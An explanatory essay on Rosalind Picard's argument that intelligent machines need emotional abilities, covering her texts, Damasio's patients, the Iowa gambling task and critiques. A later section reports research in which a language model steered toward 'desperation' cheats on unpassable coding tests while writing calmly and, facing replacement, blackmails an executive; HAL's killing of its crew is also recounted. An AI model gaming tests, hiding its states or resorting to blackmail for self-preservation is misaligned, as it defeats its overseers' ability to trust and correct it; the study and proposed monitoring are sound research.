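# Rosalind Picard's claim that intelligent machines need emotional abilities

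## What Picard claimed in 1995 and 1997

Affective computing is the part of computer science that deals with emotion. It covers machines that detect emotion in people, express it, or have internal processes that resemble it. The name comes from Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab. Her sixteen-page technical report *Affective Computing* (1995) sketched the field, and her book of the same title (1997) set out its aims at length. Picard makes two claims in both texts. The interaction claim is that computers must recognise and express emotion to deal intelligently with people. The decision claim is that computers need emotions, or mechanisms that work like them, to make good decisions. Picard was firm about the interaction claim from the start, but her wording of the decision claim changes from text to text, so how much she was asserting depends a good deal on which sentence one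 reads.

### From image patterns to emotion

Picard trained as an electrical engineer and worked on digital signal processing and integrated circuits, as Durham reported in *A HAL of a way to take the chip off Marvin's cold shoulder* (1998). She joined the MIT faculty in 1991 and worked there on modelling patterns in images and video. In her 2010 memoir, also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard recalled two recurring problems in this work. A vision system could pick out edges or tell a dog from a cat, but nobody knew how to make it find what a person would consider interesting. Nobody could give a computer a sense of shifting priorities either. Engineers could approximate one with a "brittle mathematical specification" that covered the cases they knew in advance, but the programs failed when something new turned up, and the space of possibilities they had to consider became intractable.

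A book by the neurologist Richard Cytowic, which Picard read one Christmas, led her to emotion. It was about synaesthesia, a condition in which the senses seem to cross and a person may feel shapes while tasting food. Cytowic found that during these episodes activity could fall in the cortex while it rose in the limbic system, a group of deeper structures involved in attention, memory and emotion. Picard had assumed that the cortex handled perception. She spent the holidays and part of January writing up her arguments and sent the paper to a journal. The journal rejected it, and one reviewer thought the content better suited to an in-flight magazine. The paper remained a technical report, but Picard still renamed her research group "Affective Computing" in August 1995.

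In both texts, Picard reacted against rule-based artificial intelligence, such as expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as a large set of explicit rules and reason by applying them. She granted that these systems have useful applications, but thought rules were not enough for understanding human behaviour and intelligence. Drawing on a remark by Andrew Fletcher, she compared rules to a nation's laws and emotions to its songs, since a society needs its laws but songs do more to move people.

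### What the terms mean

Affect is Picard's broad word for emotions, moods and related states. In First Monday's *FM Interviews*, she said she had not used "emotive" because it is too close to "emotional", which suggests irrational behaviour, and to "emote", which is only about expression. She also wanted a word that included attention and interest, which several theorists count as affective phenomena but not as emotions.

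The definition of affective computing changed slightly. In the report it is computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In the book the last part reads "deliberately influences". The extra word does some work, because a computer that crashes and enrages its owner influences emotion too, and without "deliberately" nearly all computing would qualify. (In the memoir Picard dated the later wording to 1995, which is not what the report has.)

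In 1995, Picard treated emotion recognition as inference, because no one can observe another person's emotional state directly. A machine can measure expression in the face, voice, posture or skin conductance, and "recognizing emotions" is shorthand for finding behaviour that corresponds "with high probability" to an underlying emotion. She illustrates this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool that infers a sequence of unseen states from their visible effects. Suppose a person is always in a state of interest, joy or distress. The model has a probability for each move between states, and one would expect a move from interest to joy to be more likely than a move from distress to joy. It also has a probability for each observation, such as a change in the voice, given each state. For a series of observations v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, the machine searches for the sequence of states s₁,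 s₂, s₃ and so on that maximizes the product of all the terms Pr(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × Pr(vₜ | sₜ).

Picard thought a computer could recognize emotions without a single model that fits everyone. One person's signals only had to be consistent in a given context, since a personal computer could train on its owner. The machine doesn't need an emotion of its own to do this, so success at recognition would neither support nor weaken her claim about emotion in decision-making.

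### The interaction claim

In the report's summary, Picard wrote, without the qualifier "may", that computers that are to interact naturally and intelligently with people "need the ability to at least recognize and express affect". Durham, who interviewed Picard after the book came out, had the impression that she found the case for recognition almost self-evident.

Picard's main example is a computer piano teacher that follows the pupil's timing and phrasing and distinguishes interest, pleasure and distress. If the pupil is playing well and enjoying it, the teacher offers harder exercises. If it detects frustration and many mistakes, it slows down and encourages the pupil. If it detects distress without mistakes, the pupil may be playing a moving requiem, or a key may be stuck, or the teacher may need to ask. A program that detected only wrong notes would miss this distress. In 1995 Picard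 wanted the teacher to try to maximise pleasure and interest and minimise distress. By 1997 she had qualified this, writing that the tutor "should not always just try to make the user happy", nor simply make the lesson easier when the pupil is upset.

The example is a good argument that affect is useful information for a teacher, but a weaker one that a teaching program *needs* it, since a pupil can also press a button to ask for help. Picard answered in the book that pupils should have that option, but that systems that offer suggestions unprompted can teach better. She added that a human teacher would notice mounting frustration before the pupil gave up.

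Picard based a more ambitious argument on the Turing test, in which a person converses by text with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. The tester may bring up any subject, such as a beloved song or a terrible accident. People respond to such subjects with emotion, and a machine passes only if its replies are indistinguishable from a person's. It must therefore recognize the emotion in the tester's words and reply fittingly. Picard concluded in 1995 that a machine "clearly" cannot pass without perceiving and expressing emotions. She argued that this holds even though the test is limited to text, because text carries emotion too. Aristotle taught speakers to arouse feeling with words, and people read a mood into email whether or not the sender meant one.

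This argument seems right for recognition and expression, at least if the tester thinks to raise such subjects. It does not support the idea that the machine must have emotions. In the report Picard described the test as one of duplicating mental activity, "both cortical and limbic", but the tester sees only replies, so a machine that faked emotion well enough would pass. In a footnote to the same report, Picard wagered that computers will someday be better than humans at feigning emotions. Picard was more careful about the test in the book, saying that it cannot prove that a machine or a person thinks, and noting that some intelligent people have failed it.

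The experimental support came from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford, who repeated classic experiments on how people treat one another, but replaced one of the people with a computer. One experiment tested politeness. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly to that person's face than to a third party. As Picard described the experiment, a person takes a short lesson from a computer, evaluates the lesson on that computer, and then evaluates it again on a different one. People gave kinder evaluations on the computer that had taught them. In the First Monday interview, Picard illustrated the difference as "really great" on the first computer and "great" on the second. The Stanford findings held even for computer science students, who know that computers have no feelings.

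Picard inferred from this that, since people communicate emotion naturally with each other, they would interact more naturally with computers that recognise and express it. This inference goes beyond the politeness experiment, in which, as she described it, people treated a machine socially even though it could not read or show affect. The result therefore cannot show that computers need affective abilities for people to interact with them socially, but it does make it plausible that people miss those abilities when they are absent. Picard suggested that this may be why users click again and again on something that does not work, as if the computer would eventually notice their frustration. In the First Monday interview, she also worried that machines harm people by constantly ignoring their emotions, but she cited no study of this.

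### The decision claim and its changing wording

Picard based her claim that machines need emotion to make good decisions mainly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had frontal-lobe damage. Their intelligence was normal, but they had too little emotion and made disastrous choices. Picard likened them to expert systems, which have above-average knowledge of some field but are "relatively unintelligent at making decisions".

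In the opening pages of the report, Picard said she was not proposing to build "emotional computers". In the abstract, she wrote only that affective computers "might" make better decisions. But in the summary, she wrote that, given the neurological evidence, building computers that make intelligent decisions "may require" building computers that "have emotions", a phrase she put in quotation marks herself.

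The 1997 book's first sentence proposes giving computers the ability to recognise, express "and in some cases, 'have' emotions". Its strongest statement about decisions comes later in the introduction, which says that for computers to be truly effective at making decisions, they "will have to have emotions or emotion-like mechanisms" working alongside their rules. "Will have to" is stronger than the 1995 "may require", but the 1997 sentence also accepts something less than emotions. An emotion-like mechanism is any process that does a job emotion does in people, such as marking an option as bad, and it can run without anyone feeling anything. It therefore isn't obvious that the 1997 sentence commits Picard to more than the 1995 one did.

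The preface lacks that qualification. In the passage quoted in *Thinking About Emotional Machines*, a 1998 review in MIT Technology Review, Picard concluded that if computers are to be "genuinely intelligent", to adapt to people and to interact naturally with them, they will need to recognise and express emotions, "to have emotions", and to have emotional intelligence, the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer's term for skill in monitoring one's own and other people's feelings and using them to guide thought and action. Picard did not specify there which abilities each goal requires. A reader who accepts that natural interaction requires recognising emotions could therefore agree with the sentence without noticing that they had also agreed that intelligence requires having them. In the book's closing passage, also quoted in the review, Picard made the milder claim that designers can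 "take the risk" of making machines that have emotions, at least in the ways that help with interaction and decisions.

Two later remarks by Picard narrow the claim further. *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999), a paper on human-computer interaction, begins by saying that not all computers need emotional abilities and that some machines are fine as "rigid tools". This is compatible with the preface if the preface concerns only machines that aim at genuine intelligence, though the preface does not make that limit obvious. Picard (2003) recalled that the book had expressed "serious doubt" about machines that might actually have feelings. She had said much the same in 1995, in the footnote with the wager, where she explained that she meant "having emotions" only as a description, the way one might label a computer's state "frustration" when it has received too much conflicting information.

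The most defensible version of the decision claim is that a machine which must choose well in complicated, unpredictable situations will need something that serves the same function as emotions in people. A reviewer in *Books : reviews* (2001) accepted the interaction claim as "reasonable enough" but doubted even this version of the decision claim. The reviewer granted that people may use emotions to weight their options, but asked why a computer should use the same mechanism. The reviewer also suggested that if any such weighting counts as emotion, then emotion might emerge from a good decision-maker rather than having to be designed in. If "emotion" is used that broadly, the decision claim is also close to true by definition.

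### Four kinds of computer, and one that Picard left out

In the report, Picard sorted computers by two abilities. The cells of her table contain only numerals, so the descriptions below come from her discussion of it.

| | Cannot express affect | Can express affect |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot perceive affect | I. Most computers of 1995 | II. Computers with natural-sounding voices or expressive faces |
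| Can perceive affect | III. Computers that adjust to the user's state, such as a better teacher | IV. Computers that do both |

Picard wrote that Category I machines recognize and express less affect than a dog. Category II was the furthest along technically, and even the smiling disk icon on a Macintosh showed a hint of it. She thought Category III would reassure people who are uneasy about emotional computers. Category IV offers the fullest communication between person and machine, but she added that it does not imply a computer driven by its emotions.

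Picard acknowledged that the table has no rows for whether a computer can induce emotions in its user, since computers, like all media, already do. It also has no columns for whether a computer can act on emotions. She considered building emotion into a machine's motives a different matter from recognizing and expressing emotion, with ethical and philosophical implications beyond the scope of her essay. All the applications she went on to describe, from expressive email to clothing that senses stress, come from categories II to IV. Using emotions to make decisions is a way of acting on them, so the table doesn't cover it, although Picard said in the same report that intelligent decisions may require it.

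### The HAL dilemma

Picard was cautious because of HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL talks fluently, notices when a crewman is upset and says it feels better. It also comes to fear that the crew will disconnect it, and kills all but one of them.

Following Cytowic, Picard held that the limbic system's ability to judge what is good or bad and what deserves attention makes a creature more flexible and intelligent, but also less predictable. She concluded that computers without emotion are "not likely to attain creative and intelligent behavior", but that if they have too much of it, "we, the maker, may be eliminated by our creation". She argued that relying on rules would not resolve this dilemma. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws meant to keep them from harming anyone, but in some cases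 the laws conflict and the robot cannot reach a decision, rather like Damasio's patients.

The first half of the dilemma is supported by neurology, but the second is supported only by a film and an episode of *Star Trek*, which can show what people fear about emotional machines but not how likely it is. Picard did not blame emotion for HAL's behavior, either. She pointed out to Durham that HAL misbehaves only after emotional stress has caused a malfunction, and that a tougher computer might have coped. But she also said she was not sure anyone would ever be able to promise the good effects of emotion in machines without the bad ones.

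Picard proposed making a machine's emotional states visible. The idea grew out of videophone experiments at Bell Labs, where she and her colleagues found that they liked to see both the other person and the image that person was receiving of them. She argued that a computer that reads its user's emotions should likewise display the emotions it has detected, so that the user can see its mistakes. If scientists persist in giving computers internal emotional states, people should be able to observe those too. Had HAL's emotions been visible in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the crew would have seen its fear as soon as it learned of their plan to switch it off, and the film's story would not have worked.

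This is easy enough to build for a state that an engineer has defined and labelled, such as the "frustration" in Picard's footnote. It is harder if nobody knows which of the machine's internal states amounts to fear, or if the machine can influence the display. Picard was aware of the second possibility by the time the book appeared. MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential* lists, among the concerns raised at her launch lecture, that computers might learn to feign affect and "manipulate or deceive us".

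## What it means for a computer to have emotions

People have to decide which of a machine's states count as emotions before they can make those emotions visible. Picard worked from lists of what a machine would need rather than from a single definition. The lists are easy to confuse because they overlap and two of them have four entries.

The preface to Picard's 1997 book lists four abilities: recognising emotions, expressing them, having them, and emotional intelligence. Chapter 2 divides "having" emotions into five components. *Understanding emotions*, a set of notes on the book, describes these as criteria for a system to have emotions. In a later chapter, *What Does It Mean for a Computer to Have Emotions?* (2003), Picard reduced the five components to four, mainly by merging two.

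| Five components (1997) | Four components (2003) |
|---|---|
| Emergent emotions and emotional behaviour | Emotional appearance |
| Fast primary emotions; cognitively generated emotions | Multiple levels of emotion generation |
| Emotional experience | Emotional experience |
| Body-mind interactions | Mind-body interactions |

Emotional intelligence belongs only partly on this list. A machine can recognise a user's emotions without having any of its own, but it cannot regulate or use emotions it lacks. Picard (2005) marked this difference in a set of slides, where she bracketed regulating and using emotions with the note "if 'have emotion'".

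In people, these abilities are hard to separate. An actress who tries to show hatred may begin to feel it, and an observer in a bad mood tends to see an ambiguous face as unfriendly. Picard pointed out in her 1997 book that engineers can build a computer with only some of these abilities, and that it need not use human mechanisms for any of them.

### Emotional appearance

A system has emotional appearance if its behaviour leads people to credit it with emotions. A machine needs very little to meet this condition. The Macintosh displayed a smile whenever it started up successfully, and Picard remarked that few people would mistake that for a genuine feeling. The smile conveys some information, but it has no effect on what the computer does next.

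The vehicles neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in 1984 are a harder case. One has two light sensors, each wired to the motor on its own side. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp. It looks afraid of the light. If each sensor is wired to the opposite motor instead, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, so it looks aggressive. Nobody put fear or aggression into the design, which is why the 1997 list calls such emotions "emergent".

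Unlike the Macintosh's smile, the vehicle's "fear" affects its behavior by keeping it away from lamps. But the vehicle has no state of fear apart from the swerving, so when the lamp goes out, nothing remains that could make it more cautious about the next one.

A computer also doesn't need to appear emotional to have emotions. Picard's usual example was Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who has emotions but suppresses their expression. Most viewers think he has none.

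### Two routes to an emotion

The second component is about how emotions arise. Picard wanted machines to have at least a fast route to emotion and a reasoned one, and based the fast route on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's work on fear in rats. A rat that hears a tone before each electric shock soon freezes at the tone alone. Picard reported that rats could still learn this after LeDoux and his colleagues had removed the auditory cortex, which scientists had thought necessary for hearing. For simple tones, a direct path from lower auditory areas to the amygdala, a structure central to fear, was enough. A similar path in people probably makes them jump aside when a large object looms, before the slower path through the cortex identifies it as a beach ball.

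A machine with the fast route would need a crude detector that can interrupt its other activity, and a slower process that can correct the detector. Picard saw a practical case for part of this in a robot that Cynthia Breazeal was working on at the Media Lab. The robot could move in 61 independent ways, some of which would damage it, and repairs were difficult. Breazeal wanted to give it internal warnings that would steer it away from harmful movements. Picard said these would "function, like emotions", though they would do only a small part of what an emotion system does.

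Two routes may be too few, since Ortony, Norman and Revelle distinguish three levels of processing: reactive, routine and reflective. The reactive level takes in perceptions and moves the body, but it represents only the present and a primitive version of the past. The reflective level has no direct contact with the senses or muscles, but it can process hypothetical situations. An animal could presumably fear a looming object with the reactive level alone, whereas regret over something that might have gone differently seems to require the reflective level.

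For the reasoned route, Picard drew on a model that the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. It derives emotions from appraisals, which are judgements of how events, actions and objects bear on a person's goals, standards and tastes. Joy, for instance, is being pleased about a desirable event. Let D be the desirability of the event to the person, and let G stand for general factors that intensify emotions, such as unexpectedness. The rule for joy is then:

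- If D > 0, the potential for joy is P = f(D, G).
- If P is greater than a threshold T, the intensity of joy is P − T. Otherwise it is zero.

The model does not specify the function f, so suppose that it multiplies D and G. A student passes an exam she cares about (D = 0.8) but had half expected to pass (G = 0.5). The potential for joy is therefore 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, she feels joy at an intensity of 0.1. If a bad mood raises the threshold to 0.5, she feels no joy from the same news.

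A programmer can write this rule in a few lines, but Ortony, Clore and Collins did not think the program would then have joy. They meant the model to help computers reason about people's emotions.

The rule also gives only the intensity at one moment. To describe how it changes afterwards, Picard compared an emotion to the sound of a struck bell, which rises quickly and then fades as y = ae^(−bt), where a sets the height of the response and b how fast it decays. If another strike comes before the sound has died away, the sounds add up. If each strike adds 1 and half the sound is left when the next one comes, the first three peaks are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Picard's example is a man called Bruno, whose boss fires him and who grows angrier as he thinks about his wife and children, with each thought acting as another strike. She warned that intensity is an abstraction, since nobody has a reliable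 way to measure when an emotion begins or how strong it is.

### Mind-body interactions

An emotion also affects memory, attention, judgement and the body, and they affect it in turn. Picard cited experiments in which people quickly wrote down words they heard. Happy people were more inclined to write "presents" than "presence", and sad people "banned" rather than "band". A machine would therefore need states that alter its other processes and change in response to them. The number for joy in the worked example does neither until a programmer connects it to those processes.

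Picard's example of artificial pain shows that a connection may not be enough. Patients who could not feel pain received devices that correctly signalled when they were in danger of injuring themselves, but they switched the signals off. Ordinary pain takes over a person's attention and is hard to ignore. If a robot's planning program can weigh a damage warning like any other input, or discard it, the warning lacks much of what pain does for people. Even if an engineer made the warning impossible to switch off, the robot would not necessarily feel pain.

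### Picard's doubt about feeling

In the 1997 scheme, emotional experience has three parts: cognitive awareness of the emotion, awareness of the accompanying bodily changes, and the subjective feeling. The first two seem partly possible to build, since a robot can record and label its own states and monitor its temperature or battery. However, nobody knows how to build the subjective feeling, or how to check whether a machine has it. Picard could therefore regard the appearance of emotion, its generation, and mind-body interactions as largely engineering problems while doubting that a machine would feel anything.

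She sounds less doubtful in some interviews. In 1998 she told First Monday that emotions might make it possible for computers "to FEEL that what they believe is true". When The Independent's *Network* asked her that year about Yuppy, a virtual puppy whose program labelled its internal states with terms such as "feel good" and "feel bad", Picard conceded that it did not feel in the sense in which she could "imagine a virtual creature ultimately feeling". She seems to have left open the possibility that computers could feel, while denying that any existing system did.

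Engineers could not settle whether a machine has emotions just by building in every mechanism on a list. Picard considered this approach in the 2003 chapter, supposing for the sake of argument that human emotion involves 60 mechanisms. Even if a machine had all 60, the list might be incomplete, since theorists still disagree about what emotions are. Counting mechanisms also cannot establish whether the machine feels anything, because it would have feelings if feeling is simply what having those 60 amounts to, but not if feeling is a 61st item.

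Some philosophers think emotions don't require feelings. In *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, Hamilton (2014) argues that two MIT robots, Kismet and Leonardo, lack subjective feelings but can have emotions, because they judge events by their own needs and goals and act accordingly. John Searle had objected to such claims by pointing out that a model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Hamilton replies that neurons are mechanical too, so being mechanical cannot rule out emotions. This is a fair answer to the argument that mechanical things can't have emotions, but it doesn't show that Kismet has the right kind of mechanisms.

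In *Can Machines Have Emotions*, Vaidya (2025) defends a similar view for machines with artificial general intelligence. Vaidya argues that anger requires judgement but no particular feeling or bodily state, and cites people's ability to regulate their emotions as support. If Hamilton or Vaidya is right, a machine could have emotions without satisfying Picard's third component. But that conclusion would be about what the word "emotion" means, and would not resolve her doubt about whether machines can feel.

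### The four components in a language model

Picard was writing about systems that would have emotional states only if an engineer built them in. A large language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and its developers then train it to answer as an assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their own company, Anthropic.

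The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion. It was told never to use the word or a direct synonym. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result was a vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to the emotion. They could then measure how active the vector was in any new text, or "steer" the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it from them.

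The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also found emotion vectors that influence behaviour in small models, including ones with as few as 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

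Language models have emotional appearance. They write that they are delighted or concerned, but this is very weak evidence of emotion, since they learned to write this way from people's writing. In a more interesting case, the appearance was missing. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate at which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. Yet in a transcript they examined, the steered model cheated in calm, methodical prose. An internal state had changed the model's behaviour without showing in its writing, which is the reverse of the Macintosh's smile.

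The model partly matches Picard's account of emotion generation. During one of these tasks, without steering, the "desperate" vector grew more active as attempts failed and subsided once a workaround passed the tests. That looks like an appraisal of progress towards a goal, though nobody wrote a rule for it. The early layers mostly represent the emotional tone of nearby words, and later layers incorporate the context. But the model produces no output until every layer has run, so it has no real counterpart to jumping aside before the slower route finishes.

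The evidence is strongest for mind-body interactions, at least for the mental half. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) had already shown that researchers can change how a model perceives the emotion in a text while preserving the text's meaning, but that result concerns recognizing emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that emotion vectors can also change a model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity made the model more likely to prefer that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely.

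They also used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They tested an early version of the model because the finished version recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful. The early version resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at a twentieth of the typical size of the activations, raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting it, or adding "calm", reduced the rate to zero. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage.

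A language model lacks the bodily half of emotion, since it has no heartbeat or hormones. Picard might not have considered this a serious problem, since she wrote that computers have bodies too, "albeit very different ones from ours". A bigger difference is that the vectors don't behave like Picard's bell. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting state that fades over time. They trained a separate detector to look for one, and it did well on dialogues written for the purpose, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content. The model may instead work out the emotion again from earlier text whenever it is relevant. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story, so an active "desperate" vector does not by itself mean that the assistant is desperate.

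Sofroniew and colleagues think it would understate their results to conclude that the model only represents emotions, as a novelist does, and has none. Their reason is that the model acts by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes that character shapes what the model does. They call this "functional emotions", which is close to what Picard meant by emotion-like mechanisms.

None of the experiments tested for emotional experience. The researchers write that functional emotions "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions", and they leave open whether a machine could have such experience. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* describes what it measures as closer to a "cognitive-behavioral representation of emotion" than to biological affect.

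The vectors could still help make a machine's emotional states visible, as Picard envisioned. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring them during use, so that a surge of desperation or anger prompts extra scrutiny. They also warn against training models just to stop expressing negative emotions, because the models might keep those states and learn to hide them.

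## Does good decision-making require emotion?

An emotion vector can change a model's choices without the model needing it to choose well. Picard's decision claim is about need, and her argument for it has four steps:

1. Some people with frontal-lobe damage do well on intelligence tests, but show little emotion and make disastrous decisions.
2. Their decisions are bad because they have too little emotion.
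3. Computers, like people, face more options than they could ever examine.
4. Computers therefore need emotions or emotion-like mechanisms to make good decisions.

Few people dispute the description of the patients. The controversy is over why the patients behave as they do and whether a machine would have to solve the problem the way a brain does.

### Damasio's patients

Damasio's best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, had a family and a successful business career before a brain tumour and the surgery for it damaged his frontal lobes. He still did well on IQ tests. But as the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman recounted in *Damasio's Error* (2009), he became impulsive, persisted with unimportant tasks, and could not choose between two equally good options when the decision mattered. He ended up poor, without a steady job or his family.

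According to Picard, when Elliot had to schedule an appointment, he would consider one time, then another that might suit him better if he was on that side of town, and so on without end. He apparently felt none of the embarrassment most people feel when someone is staring at them and waiting. She added that patients like Elliot may keep putting money into a bad investment until they have none left.

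Damasio's theory of somatic markers would explain both why Elliot could not stop searching when he had to pick an appointment and why the investor fails to learn from losses. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain links that kind of choice to the unpleasant bodily state. The next time the person considers something similar, the brain brings back part of that state as a "gut feeling", and the person drops the option before comparing it carefully with the rest. A person without these markers would have to compare every option, and would have no gut feeling to discourage them from repeating a choice that led to a loss.

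According to *Descartes Error*, a set of course notes on Damasio's 1994 book, Damasio suggested that Elliot's lack of emotion had made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat", so that no option stood out. But he also suggested that the landscape might instead be "too shifty and unsustained", possibly because of a subtle defect in working memory, which holds information in mind for short periods. If Elliot's problem was holding on to his evaluations long enough to use them, more emotion would not necessarily have helped him.

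### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to test this kind of decision, and described the game in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994). A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know how the decks differ.

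| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per card | $100 | $50 |
| Total gains over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Total penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Healthy players sampled all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept going back to A and B.

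In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They tested ten healthy players and six patients. After a few losses, usually by about the tenth card, the healthy players began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck, although they could not yet say that anything was wrong with it. By about the fiftieth card they had a hunch, and by the eightieth, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad. The other three still chose well. None of the patients sweated before drawing from a bad deck. Three patients worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them.

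Those three patients are the most striking evidence for Damasio's theory, because they knew what to do but did not do it. Later studies weakened the rest of the case. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions during the game. By the time players chose well, they could nearly always say which decks were better, so their choices could be explained without an unconscious bodily signal.

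Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found a problem with the order of the cards. The bad decks begin with wins, and in deck B the first penalty comes only at the ninth card, so players learn to like these decks and then have to change their minds. In 2005, Fellows and Farah reported that when they moved the penalties earlier in the decks, patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients had trouble reversing a preference they had learned. That is a handicap in life, since a good investment can go bad, but it is narrower than an inability to attach good or bad feelings to options.

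Other researchers tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that greatly reduces bodily responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate. The patients showed no impairment on the task. This result is compatible with Damasio's theory, because he had proposed that the brain can also simulate a bodily state without producing it. That proposal would help Picard's case, since a computer could presumably simulate a bodily state too. But it makes the theory harder to test, because measuring bodily responses would not settle whether a marker was involved.

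### Synaesthesia and fear learning

Picard also used Cytowic's work on synaesthesia and LeDoux's on fear to argue that emotion is involved in functions people had attributed to the cortex. Cytowic had expected to find the explanation for synaesthesia in a cortical area where vision, touch and hearing converge, but his scans pointed to the limbic system. In 1995 Picard concluded that the limbic system plays a "central role" in sensory perception, though by 1997 she was calling it a "significant role".

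This evidence now looks weak. The blood-flow result came from one man, Michael Watson, whom Picard quotes as saying that the chicken did not have enough points. Later brain-imaging studies of people who see colours when they hear words found increased activity in parts of the visual cortex that respond to colour. Synaesthesia is also much more common than Picard thought. She gave a rate of ten people in a million, but in 2006 Julia Simner and colleagues found some form of it in about 4% of the people they tested. Even if Cytowic had been right about the limbic system, his finding would have been about perception, and applying it to decision-making would have required a further argument.

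LeDoux's finding that rats can learn to fear a simple tone without an auditory cortex has held up much better, though Picard noted that more complex sounds do require one. However, LeDoux came to think that "fear" was the wrong word. In *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014), he argued that the circuits involved detect threats and trigger defences, and that the conscious feeling of fear depends on other processes. This supports the idea that an emotion-like mechanism can work without feeling, but it doesn't show whether someone comparing two investments needs such a mechanism.

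Because more connections run from the limbic system to the cortex than in the other direction, Picard suggested that the limbic influence "may actually be the greater of the two". But the number of connections is a poor measure of influence, since it leaves out how strong they are and what they carry.

### A million paths

Picard uses the problem of search to connect the evidence from patients to computers. In 1995 she wrote that "emotion wards off an infinite logical search". Suppose a planner has to make six decisions in a row, with ten options each time. There are 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible paths, and examining them all at one second each takes more than eleven days. If something like a somatic marker discards seven of the ten options at each step, only 3⁶, or 729, paths remain, and examining them takes about twelve minutes.

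This works only if the markers are accurate. If each step has a 5% chance of discarding the option the best plan requires, the best plan survives all six steps only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). So the planner needs a way to learn from experience which options are usually bad.

Computer programs already do this with learned estimates of value. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate its chances of winning from a position. Using both, it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Saying that AlphaGo had a bad feeling about the moves it ignored would not help anybody predict what it did next.

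In the 1995 report, Picard wrote that a surprisingly large number of computer models implicitly consider the limbic response, and gave the example of backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. Paul Werbos, who helped invent it, said he got the idea from Freud, who thought that people attach emotional energy to objects and that this energy flows backwards along chains of cause and effect. If A leads to B with a strength of 0.5, and B has a value of −10, then A receives a value of −5. This is a lot like a somatic marker, because an option gets a bad mark for its past results.

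Backpropagation now trains nearly all neural networks, including large language models. If it counts as an emotion-like mechanism, machines met Picard's requirement before she stated it. Her criticism would still apply to the expert systems she had in mind, which couldn't learn what mattered in this way, but it would give engineers no reason to add anything to a system that already learns values.

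Perhaps emotion adds a broader influence on thought and behavior. A frightened person becomes more cautious about many things, remembers different events and pays attention to different sounds, whereas AlphaGo's low rating of a move affects only its play. A machine would have something closer to an emotion if one failure affected everything else it was doing. It is unclear whether this would improve its decisions, and the need to narrow a search does not show whether it would.

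### Sloman's objections

Sloman thought the argument from Damasio's patients was invalid. In *Damasio's Error*, he summarised it as claiming that intelligence requires emotion because damage to the frontal lobes impairs both. He compared this to arguing that a car needs a working horn to start because damage to the battery stops both the horn from working and the car from starting. The horn and the starter motor both depend on the battery, but either can break while the other still works.

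Damasio's patients may have lost some mechanism that both emotion and good decisions depend on. This is hard to rule out because brain injuries rarely damage just one thing. Discover's *thinking faster* reported that the damage in these patients reliably included at least one of three areas, and any of these could have several functions. Better evidence would come from people who had lost only one of the two abilities. Someone with very little emotion who still ran a business well would be strong evidence against Picard's explanation of Elliot.

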